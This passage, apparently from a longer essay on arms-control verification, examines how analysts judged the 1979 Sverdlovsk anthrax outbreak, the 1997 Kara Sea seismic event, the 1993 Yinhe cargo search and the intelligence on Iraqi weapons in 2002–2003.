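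Moscow replied in March 1980 that people had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible, since anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution. It also fitted the timing of the deaths better than an airborne release did. A cloud of spores passes in hours, and textbooks put the incubation period of inhaled anthrax at about a week, so a single release should have caused a short burst of cases. But people in Sverdlovsk had kept dying for six weeks. In *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Meselson recalls joining a CIA working group on the question. The group rated airborne infection "probable", the middle of the agency's three grades of confidence, between "possible" and "confirmed". He was unconvinced, mainly because of the incubation period.

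In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking to visit the city. He and three colleagues who had attended the meetings were more cautious in a later paper than he had been in his testimony. They wrote that they had found the account plausible but in need of more evidence.

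Experiments from the 1950s, which researchers rediscovered only later, had shown that the textbooks were wrong and that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause disease. As with the Soviet nuclear tests, a wrong constant led analysts to misread good data, but in Sverdlovsk the error made a guilty state look innocent.

### Mapping the victims

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. As president of Russia, he told George Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from a biological weapons installation. That May, he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. His statements were strong evidence because he had little to gain from a false confession, but he gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological disarmament expressed doubt.

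Meselson was able to take a team to the city that June. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes this visit and a second one in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the government had drawn up a list of 68 dead to compensate their families. Guillemin and Russian colleagues visited relatives to ask where each person had lived and worked, and whether they had worked days or nights. They combined these interviews with evidence from gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists to identify 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

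Tainted meat would have infected people scattered among the households that bought it, while a cloud would have infected people along a line downwind of its source. The victims' homes were spread over the southern part of the city. But when the team plotted where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April, 60 of the locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the city limit.

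Five reservists who neither lived nor worked in the strip helped to fix the date. They had attended daytime classes that began at the neighbouring army base on Monday 2 April. The earliest onset of illness the team could establish was on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that, between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. During the rest of the month it blew in that direction less than 2% of the time.

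The livestock deaths provided an independent check. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 kilometres south of the city, all on the same line as the human cases. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims' daytime workplaces and these distant villages lay on one line with the wind, although it could have explained a cluster in the southern districts alone. The timing also fit the meat theory poorly, because the first livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis occurred on 5 April, a day after the first human case.

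Autopsy specimens also showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. In 1998 a Russian general still denied that the laboratory was responsible, arguing among other things that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

The map showed where the spores came from but not what the laboratory was doing with them, and the convention allows defensive research. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which would be consistent with such research. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, thought the estimate laughable, and American analysts spoke of pounds. Better evidence of a violation came from people who had worked in the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the programme who defected in 1992, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and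 others explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

### What Washington knew when it spoke

The Soviet government confirmed within weeks that there had been an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and the argument was about how people had caught it. American analysts had émigré reports, satellite images and intercepted signals, which are prone to different errors. They had also begun by treating the rumours as unproven. With yellow rain, it was never certain that any attacks had happened. The main evidence was testimony from a selected group of witnesses and a laboratory result that nobody had repeated, and the testimony had shaped the search for the toxin. A national intelligence estimate of February 1982 still called the case "thoroughly convincing", though it acknowledged that the evidence on the Soviet role was not scientific proof.

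At the time, an outsider who could not see the satellite images had little reason to trust one charge more than the other. The reports from Sverdlovsk were mostly second-hand, the six weeks of deaths remained unexplained, and an American physicist who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual.

### The costs

Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain case probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both charges came from the same agencies. Crocker reasons in the opposite direction, treating the discovery of a huge Soviet weapons programme as a vindication of the yellow rain charge. The discovery does raise the prior odds that Moscow would have supplied a toxin, but it does not strengthen the evidence from the leaf sample or the interviews. Meselson and Robinson say that no evidence has emerged that the programme included trichothecenes. Alibek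 said the Soviet Union had stopped work on toxins as battlefield weapons after 1973, although Tucker cautions that some parts of the programme were closed to Alibek.

The United States failed to apply the lesson about independent checks in August 1998, when it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. It relied largely on one soil sample that appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Tucker notes that there were again no control samples and no confirmation from a neutral laboratory, and that the United States failed to persuade opinion abroad.

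The Hmong lost credibility as witnesses. Critics described them as superstitious and quick to believe rumours, although American interviewers had asked leading questions and converted the seasons refugees gave into dates. The joint team was fairer, reporting that the question was whether the refugees were accurate observers, not whether they lied. The argument over yellow spots also drew attention away from the real bombing and shelling that had driven the Hmong out of Laos.

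Douglas Feith, a Reagan administration official, defended the early accusation by arguing that waiting for scientific proof would have risked thousands of lives. The Heritage Foundation had similarly criticised the Carter administration for not wanting to raise the issue without "absolute proof". If people are dying, this is a good argument for a low threshold of proof, and it would have justified private protests and a demand for access. But a low threshold does not require skipping a second test, and repeating the analysis of the Cambodian leaves would have taken weeks in a dispute that had already lasted three years.

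The Soviet programme continued for more than a decade after the outbreak. Moscow's refusal to admit investigators probably did more to protect it than American scientists' doubts did. The convention gave nobody the power to overrule that refusal. After the accident, the Soviet Union built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American specialists first saw the plant in 1995.

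## The Kara Sea event of August 1997: an earthquake taken for a nuclear test

In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test that almost certainly never took place. The evidence was much better than in the yellow rain case. Seismometers in several countries had recorded a small tremor, and within about an hour a computer in Virginia had located it under the Kara Sea, roughly 100 km from the Russian test site. The United States still complained to Russia and did not drop the charge until November.

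The treaty at issue was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Russia and the United States had signed but not yet ratified it, and Russia had not tested on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya since 1990. A worldwide network of sensors to monitor the treaty was partly built and already sending data to a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia.

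### From the tremor to the complaint

American analysts were already watching Novaya Zemlya that week. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a *Washington Post* reconstruction, describes satellite photographs of test equipment going into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings. The head of Russia's atomic energy ministry had recently visited. One intelligence analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for preparations for past tests. On 14 August the Air Force sent a plane with radiation detectors downwind of the site, which found no trace of an explosion.

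Moscow later explained that it had been conducting experiments without nuclear fission. In these, conventional explosives compress plutonium but no chain reaction follows, so the treaty allows them. The United States was doing the same in Nevada. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) points out that the preparations are nearly identical to those for a real test. The photographs were therefore good evidence that something was about to happen at the site, but analysts could hardly use them to tell a banned explosion from a permitted experiment.

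The tremor occurred at 02:11 GMT on Saturday 16 August. On Monday the Air Force passed the data to the CIA, which called an emergency meeting of about ten specialists from several agencies. The specialists discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because they considered those sensors poorly calibrated. From the remaining data, they concluded that the source was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

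The alert policymakers received that day left out this doubt. It placed the event at the test site and gave the coordinates of an old Russian test. Intelligence officials told Smith they could not explain the error. On 20 August the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and an American diplomat delivered another in Moscow.

The charge became public a week later, on 27 August, when the US government released a statement about a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range. The next day the *Washington Times* led with the story, quoting Pentagon officials as having "high confidence" that the event was a nuclear test of 100 to 1,000 tons. A spokesman for Russia's atomic ministry told the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1997) that the tremor was natural and came from the bottom of the Kara Sea. He was right about the location,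 but the magnitude he gave, 1 to 2, was far too low.

### Distance from the delay between P and S waves

Besides P waves, an earthquake or explosion produces shear waves (S waves), which move rock sideways. Both start at the same time, but S waves travel at about half the speed, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. As a rule of thumb, each second of delay adds about 8 km to the distance from the source. The delay at one station gives only a distance, so the source could be anywhere on a circle around that station. Analysts need several stations in different directions to find the point where the circles cross.

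The test site and the source of the August 1997 tremor are almost the same distance from FINES, a monitoring station in southern Finland, so the delay there was nearly the same as for the last Soviet test in October 1990. Van der Vink and colleagues think this coincidence misled the American analysts, who had reportedly compared the new signals with those from 1990.

Recordings from KEV, a station in the far north of Finland, could distinguish between the two places. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared the station's recordings of the same two events. The 1990 explosion was 1,048 km away. In 1997 the S waves lagged behind the P waves by about eight seconds more than in 1990. At this range each second of delay corresponds to nearly 10 km, which put the new event at 1,127 km. A mistake in the assumed wave speeds could not produce such a difference, because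 it would affect both recordings almost equally. The tremor therefore could not have come from the test site.

KEV was not part of the treaty's network, but its data were openly available. In *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Hartse (1997) also used the delay at a station on Spitsbergen and located the source beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site.

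The treaty's own network had produced the same result earlier, even though its best station for the region, ARCES in northern Norway, was under repair. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) lists the successive estimates. Ringdal directed NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological centre. The distances below are calculated from the estimated coordinates and those of the 1990 explosion.

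| Estimate | Position | Distance from the 1990 explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre, automatic, within hours | 72.79° N, 57.37° E | 108 km |
| Data centre, checked by analysts, a few days later | 72.65° N, 57.35° E | 118 km |
| NORSAR, with additional stations | 72.51° N, 57.55° E | 133 km |

Each position has an error ellipse, the area that should contain the true source with a stated probability, here 90%. NORSAR's ellipse extended about 10 km from its centre at its longest. NORSAR staff warned that the real error might be larger, but it would have had to be 13 times larger to reach the site of the 1990 explosion.

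A location ellipse shrinks as stations are added. *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, a seismologist's article in the Los Angeles Times, explained that with one or two stations the ellipse covered much of Novaya Zemlya and the surrounding sea, but that more stations moved it clear of the east coast. The CIA's specialists threw out the Russian and Swedish readings, which enlarged the ellipse until it included the test site. They had a reason to distrust those sensors, but the remaining data could not support a confident statement about the location.

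### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The location ruled out a nuclear test at the site, but in principle someone could set off an explosion at sea. The second check compares the strength of the P and S waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which produces relatively strong S waves. A low ratio of P to S energy therefore suggests an earthquake.

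At KEV, the ratio for the August event was clearly lower than for several nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya. Richards and Kim concluded that the event was an earthquake. They had no earthquake recordings from KEV for comparison, so they relied on published work for what an earthquake should look like. Hartse, however, compared the event with earthquakes in the region. Above 4 hertz, its ratio was within the range of theirs and well apart from the ratios for nuclear explosions in northern Eurasia.

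NORSAR's scientists were not persuaded. Ringdal (1997), in *P/S ratios for seismic events near Novaya Zemlya*, objected that the explosions in the KEV comparison had magnitudes of 5.5 to 6.0, while the August event was only 3.5, which means its waves were at least a hundred times smaller. NORSAR had digital recordings of large and small explosions on Novaya Zemlya, and in these the P/S ratio rose steadily with the size of the explosion. A small nuclear explosion might therefore have a low ratio too, and the ratio would then be little help in telling an explosion from an earthquake.

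His evidence also had a weakness, which he acknowledged. NORSAR is so far from Novaya Zemlya that it could use only frequencies of 1 to 3 hertz, and a study in Central Asia had found that the test worked poorly below 4 hertz but well at higher frequencies. *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and colleagues, 1998) found trouble at 3 to 5 hertz as well, because two NORSAR sensors less than 30 km apart gave ratios that differed by a factor of four for the same nuclear explosion in 1972. *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination* (Ringdal and Kremenetskaya, 1999) compared the August event with two mining explosions that a Russian station had recorded from about the same distance. One explosion had a higher ratio than the event and the other had a lower one. The paper concluded that the cause of the tremor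 "remains unresolved".

Other methods did not help much. Seismologists had used depth to identify a 1986 tremor in the same area. *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall, 1989) used recordings from distant stations to place it 24 km down, far deeper than anyone can drill. The 1997 event was too weak for distant stations, so analysts set its depth to zero to calculate its position, as they often do. The *Washington Times* then reported the zero as a measurement that did not fit an earthquake. NORSAR also looked for surface waves, which are usually weaker for explosions, and found none it could measure.

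Some evidence did not depend on the ratio. NORSAR found a second tremor of magnitude 2.6 from the same place, four hours after the first. Earthquakes commonly have aftershocks, and Richards and Kim say that those of a small nuclear explosion on Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, so a hidden test would have required a large drilling operation, and nobody had seen one. As evidence for an explosion, Ringdal and Kremenetskaya noted that the first tremor began almost exactly on a whole minute, as planned explosions often do. But an earthquake will begin within a second of a whole minute about one time in 30, and the second tremor began ten seconds past the minute.

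An earthquake is by far the most likely explanation, but specialists disagreed. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes 1997) described a "strong consensus" for an earthquake that included Norwegian experts. There was such a consensus on the location, but the Norwegian group with the most experience of the region disagreed in print about the cause.

### Why the retraction took eleven weeks

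The evidence against the charge began to arrive a day after the complaint.

| Date in 1997 | Evidence | American position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–21 August | NORSAR tells the Pentagon that the event was at sea, at least 100 km from the site | The State Department complains to Moscow |
| 27–28 August | University seismologists start to collect open data | Officials speak publicly of "explosive characteristics" |
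| Early September | An Air Force study places the event 130 km from the site | The CIA's committee reports in secret that the event was at sea and unconnected with the site |
| September | British scientists report a likeness to the 1986 earthquake | Officials call the event "unresolved" |
| 17–23 October | Richards and Kim publish in *Nature* | A White House official still says an explosion is more likely than not |
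| 4 November | Four outside experts have reviewed the case | The CIA says the event was almost certainly not nuclear |

The Air Force study was classified, but in mid-September a Pentagon spokesperson said it had found that the tremor was most likely a small earthquake (Nilsen, 1997).

Suspicion of a nuclear test should have ended once the tremor's estimated location changed. The activity on Novaya Zemlya had made the tremor suspicious because the two seemed to occur at the same place and time. If the tremor came from 130 km away, the activity was no longer evidence about its cause. The CIA's committee accepted this within three weeks, but Robert Bell, the National Security Council's director for defence programmes, seems not to have heard. On 17 October he told Smith that the technical assessment still favoured an explosion.

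The CIA was also reluctant to call the event an earthquake because it had few records of earthquakes in the area. "We like our judgment to be based on positive evidence," one intelligence official told Smith. The agency had raised the charge after two days, on partial data, but officials wanted proof of an innocent cause before withdrawing it, and the available recordings could hardly provide that.

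Smith's sources also gave less flattering reasons. Some officials still distrusted what Russia was doing on Novaya Zemlya, and some did not want to admit a mistake. In September the Defense Department withdrew permission for the head of the data centre to present its analysis at a scientific meeting, where he would have said that the event was most likely an earthquake. The official who cancelled the talk said that nobody had cleared the paper in time. Sykes suspects a political motive and says the leaks were meant to convince senators that no one could verify the treaty. He cites the timing of the leaks and the earlier conduct of the offices involved, but has no direct evidence of intent.

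In late October the CIA's director asked four outside experts to review the case. On 4 November the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported their conclusions that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity on Novaya Zemlya and "was not nuclear", but that experts could not be certain from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The Arms Control Association, in *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, contrasted this caution with the seismologists' conclusion.

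The panel could determine whether the event was nuclear, and therefore whether Russia had broken its word, from the location and from intelligence. The CIA had searched for radioactivity, underwater blast sounds and drilling, and had found none. To identify the cause of the tremor, the panel would have had to rely on the disputed P/S ratio. Some officials also wanted to explore whether the hull of a dumped Russian submarine had collapsed. NORSAR's doubts show that the panel's caution had a scientific basis. But one panel member, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith "It's an earthquake" only weeks earlier.

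Even then, the United States had not said that its accusation was wrong. Russia had called the charges unfounded and disappointing. A senior Russian scientist later told Sykes that the same accusation at the height of the Cold War would have seriously raised tensions.

### More sensitive networks record more earthquakes

An event of magnitude 3.5 is very small. The data centre first reported 3.9, but it had averaged readings from two stations without correcting for the tendency of Scandinavian stations to read high, a bias like the one in estimates of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. Sykes applied a correction and got 3.25. A well-buried nuclear explosion of that magnitude on Novaya Zemlya would have yielded about 50 tons, much less than the press reported and too little for a useful test of a modern weapon.

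Earthquakes are about ten times as common with each drop of one unit in magnitude, so a network that detects events down to magnitude 2.5 will record some 30 times as many as one that stops at 4. Seismologists knew of no natural earthquake on or near Novaya Zemlya before 1986. By the end of 1997, after Norway, Finland and Russia had installed better stations, Sykes could count five. American defence officials had called four of them suspicious or hard to identify, but Sykes says later study showed that all four were earthquakes. One, in January 1996, had a magnitude of 2.4 and was more than 200 km from the test site, yet anonymous officials told the *Washington Times* that it was a nuclear test. They too had cited activity at the site.

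Such coincidences are more likely than they seem. If Russia prepares experiments on 60 days a year, each earthquake has a one-in-six chance of falling on one of those days, and there is a 60% chance that at least one of five earthquakes will. The Nevada Test Site has more earthquakes, and four occurred there on the day of the second American experiment of this kind, so a suspicious Russian analyst could have made the same accusation against the United States.

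The same problem exists worldwide. By 1998 the data centre was locating nearly 100 events a day. If analysts mistook only one in a thousand for a possible test, they would raise about 36 false alarms a year.

But a more sensitive network also provides the data to dismiss a false alarm. Richards and Kim argued that the August event showed how well the network worked, since analysts had located it easily. They estimated that seismologists could monitor Novaya Zemlya down to magnitude 3, equivalent to a twentieth of a kiloton for an ordinary underground test or a few kilotons for one muffled in a huge cavity. Like van der Vink and his colleagues, they also urged governments to use the thousands of research stations outside the treaty's network. Van der Vink worked for a consortium that runs such stations, so he had an interest in the advice, but data from an open station had exposed the error.

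### Who judges an event under the treaty

The treaty's data centre is not allowed to say what caused an event. According to Sykes, the United States and some other countries insisted on this during the negotiations, so the centre supplies locations, magnitudes and recordings, and each government judges the cause for itself. In the United States, the Air Force and the intelligence agencies were responsible for that judgement. In August 1997 the data centre therefore had a good location for the event but no authority to contradict the CIA about its cause.

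The treaty's protocol lets the centre screen events by marking those that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear, using features such as depth, location and the relative strength of different waves. Governments can then concentrate on the rest. Screening would have helped only a little with the Kara Sea event, because its depth was unknown and its surface waves were too weak to measure.

A government that remains suspicious can ask the other side for an explanation, which the treaty requires within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. Under Article IV, the treaty's Executive Council must decide on an inspection request within 96 hours. Approval requires votes from at least 30 of its 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A government has reason to check its evidence before making a request, because if the council finds the request frivolous or abusive,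 it can charge that government the costs and suspend its right to make others.

None of this was available in 1997, and the treaty has not yet entered into force. A White House official told Smith that the episode showed why the treaty was needed, since it would provide for consultations and inspections. But an inspection may cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 18 km. If the council had relied on the CIA's coordinates, the inspectors would have gone to the test site and found equipment for permitted experiments, more than 100 km from the source of the tremor.

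### Did the false alarm affect the Senate vote?

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, while officials were still calling the event unresolved. Opponents were already citing the event as proof that nobody could verify a test ban, and Sykes expected it to play a key role in the debate. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

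The evidence that the false alarm contributed to this result is thin. Sykes (2000), a treaty supporter, reviews the arguments in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*. The senators he quotes on verification worried about tests muffled in underground caverns. Others doubted that American weapons would remain reliable without testing. He considers a newspaper report published ten days before the vote especially damaging. It revealed that the CIA thought it could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough, and it mentioned two new suspicious events on Novaya Zemlya. Sykes concludes that many senators who seemed undecided had already made up their minds.

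He does see an indirect connection. He believes that because the government did not replace or reprimand those responsible for the 1997 error, the same people "undoubtedly" misinformed senators two years later, but he offers no evidence for this. The CIA's position in 1999 did resemble its panel's 1997 conclusion that the episode showed how hard it was to identify tests with very low yields. Senators may have heard that conclusion without hearing that the data centre had located the event correctly within hours.

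## Confident charges that inspectors did not bear out: the Yinhe in 1993 and Iraq in 2003

In the summer of 1993, American officials said they knew that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship's containers and found none. Ten years later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors had searched for these programmes for almost four months without finding them. Nobody could calculate a false-alarm probability for either charge, because both were based on intelligence reports and reasoning about past behaviour. But in both cases inspectors could look for the forbidden items directly.

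### The Yinhe

American intelligence had learned that Iran had ordered a large quantity of chemicals from China that it could turn into weapons. When the Yinhe left Dalian on 15 July, the Americans began tracking and photographing it. "We know these chemicals are bound for Iran's chemical weapons plants," an unnamed intelligence official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993). The official put the cargo at "tens of tons". A naval officer identified the chemicals as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of mustard and nerve gas. The Independent's *US cargo threat* quotes an even stronger claim by Secretary of State Warren Christopher, that there were "chemical weapons on board".

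John Tkacik, then the State Department's lead intelligence analyst for China, recalls that he and his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold". *Spy vs. Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) includes extracts from Tkacik's oral history, in which some dates conflict with 1993 press reports. By his account, the CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if it heard of the charge too early. American diplomats therefore asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry only whether Chinese law forbade selling such a chemical abroad, and held back the specific charge until the ship had left Chinese waters.

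This precaution made the cargo harder to check. In Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, but the containers stood so close together that nobody could open its doors. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port.

China publicly denied the charge on 7 August and proposed a joint inspection at the first port where the ship would unload, according to the Roanoke Times' *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which all three countries had signed that January, was not yet in force, so no inspectorate existed to send. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf. Di Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme, says in Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says* that Washington kept the ship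 at sea for 24 days by forcing several countries to turn it away. The Clinton administration denied interfering with the ship's progress.

The two governments eventually agreed on a search at the Saudi port of Dammam, with Saudi officials in charge. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) called the arrangement novel and complex. Tkacik says the Americans went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors then worked through the rest of the 600 containers. Since tens of tons of chemicals are hard to overlook in such a search, the result came close to proving that none were on board at Dammam, though it could not show whether any had been on board earlier.

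On 4 September the State Department acknowledged the result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, the department's spokesman called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, and said the original information had come from several credible sources. China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, and the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light* reported that Washington refused both.

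### Why the information was wrong

Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. But unnamed sources in China told Di Hua that the chemicals had been on the original loading list and that Chinese customs had stopped them. The Chinese government, he says, learned of the shipment only by intercepting an American agent's report, and it assumed that the agent would send Washington a correction. Tkacik could not rule out that China had planted the information to embarrass the United States, but Hua denies this.

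Hua's version is unproven, but it explains more than the other versions do. If several informants had all learned of the same loading list, their reports would have agreed and all been out of date.

One senior official told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't give a good goddamn whether it was on the ship or not." The official said the important thing was that people noticed the United States would act. But if a government shows it does not care whether a suspect is guilty, states have less reason to comply.

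American suspicion of Chinese exports did have a basis. In January 1994, another search in Saudi Arabia, this time of a German ship with cargo from China, reportedly turned up banned chemicals (Los Angeles Times, *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*).

### How China has used the case

Beijing immediately used the error to cast doubt on another American charge, that China had sent parts of M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Washington had just imposed trade sanctions on China over that charge. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Chinese officials described the two accusations in the same words, to suggest that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles. The error was a reason to trust American intelligence somewhat less, but it was not evidence about whether China had sent the missile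 parts.

Van Heijst quotes Tkacik as saying that, from then on, Chinese officials cited the Yinhe whenever Americans confronted them with intelligence. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith told a congressional hearing that Chinese commentators had repeatedly cited the Yinhe as a case of American bullying. The scholars Joseph Cheng and King-lun Ngok argued in 2004 that the memory of it had shaped how China saw the collision. Chinese state media also claim that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and present this as a reason China built its own system, BeiDou.

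Robert Gates, who had recently left office as CIA director, worried that the embarrassment would make everyone on his own side "super-cautious". On Iraq, an earlier mistake had made American analysts less cautious.

### The programme that inspectors missed

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found all of it in place. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that thousands of Iraqis had been working in secret on several methods of enriching uranium. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the site the IAEA visited, in buildings its inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq also spent four years denying to UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected its other weapons from 1991, that it had made biological weapons, before admitting it in 1995.

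A discovery like this lowers the threshold for the next accusation, because it makes compliance seem less likely and a missed violation seem worse. Suppose a government thinks a state is nine times as likely to comply as to cheat, and considers a missed violation and a false accusation equally bad. In the factory example from the first section, it should accuse at an estimate of about 122, which an innocent factory exceeds about 1% of the time. Then it learns that the state cheated for years. It now thinks cheating is as likely as compliance, and a missed violation is twice as bad as a false accusation. Its threshold falls to about 113, which an innocent factory exceeds 10% of the time.

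Much of this adjustment is sensible, since a state that has cheated once may do so again, but it can go too far or last too long. In July 2004 a British inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced the assessments of Iraq. Circumstances had also changed by 2002, because UNSCOM and the Agency had spent more than seven years in Iraq and destroyed large parts of its weapons programmes.

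### The October 2002 estimate

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Four years later, as the Bush administration prepared for war, the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. In its *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), they stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its forbidden programmes. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to get one between 2007 and 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction.

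*Explaining Uncertainties*, part of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, lists another of the agencies' high-confidence judgements: "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs." The agencies supported it with the discoveries of the 1990s, which had shown how much Iraq could hide. A failure to find weapons could not count as evidence against this kind of judgement.

US intelligence analysts had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons, yet estimated that it probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly 500. They inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounts to UNSCOM that it was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. But such gaps can also come from counting errors, as they can at a reprocessing plant.

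Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and counted them as "compelling evidence" that the nuclear programme had restarted. They calculated that 25,000 such centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for about two weapons a year. The Department of Energy, whose experts knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else but agreed that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, citing the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and the lack of secrecy in buying them. The bureau added that Iraq had begun many of its other suspicious purchases well before the inspectors left.

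**Mobile laboratories.** The agencies stated as fact that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons, and none recorded a dissent. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany codenamed Curveball. AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005), an article by critics of the war, says that he provided over 100 reports and that his German handlers had warned the Americans about him. The agencies wrote that the plants could "evade detection", so inspectors who found none would not have disproved the claim.

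A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium, probably as concentrated ore. US intelligence agencies called the report unconfirmed and left it out of their key judgements. The State Department's intelligence bureau called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". President Bush nevertheless repeated the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

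The public version showed little of this disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that it left out the summary of confidence levels and did not mention the dissents by the Energy and State Departments. It also omitted the Air Force's objection that a new Iraqi drone was mainly for reconnaissance. Where agencies had disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts assess". The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the missing words line by line. Waas's *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (2006) reports that the president, unlike the public, received a one-page summary in early October that gave the Energy and State Departments' views on the tubes.

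### Almost four months of inspections

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM and was led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. The IAEA had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

UNMOVIC found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no programme to make them. It did find a few empty chemical warheads and missiles that flew farther than the 150 km the United Nations allowed. The American agencies had been right about those missiles, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision.

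On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. They had found nothing to suggest that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The documents describing the uranium deal with Niger were forgeries.

The inspections tested the intelligence about Iraq as well as Iraq itself. Blix said later that his staff had visited many sites recommended by intelligence agencies and had found something at only three, and none of it was weapons of mass destruction. Good intelligence would have led to more finds, unless Iraq had emptied the sites before inspectors arrived. Blix asked for a few more months to finish the inspections, but the invasion began before he could.

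### What investigators found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq after the invasion and questioned captured officials. It published its main findings in the autumn of 2004.

| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear programme | Restarted, according to most agencies | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
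| Aluminium tubes | For centrifuges, according to most agencies | For rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Stock destroyed in 1991, apart from some old shells |
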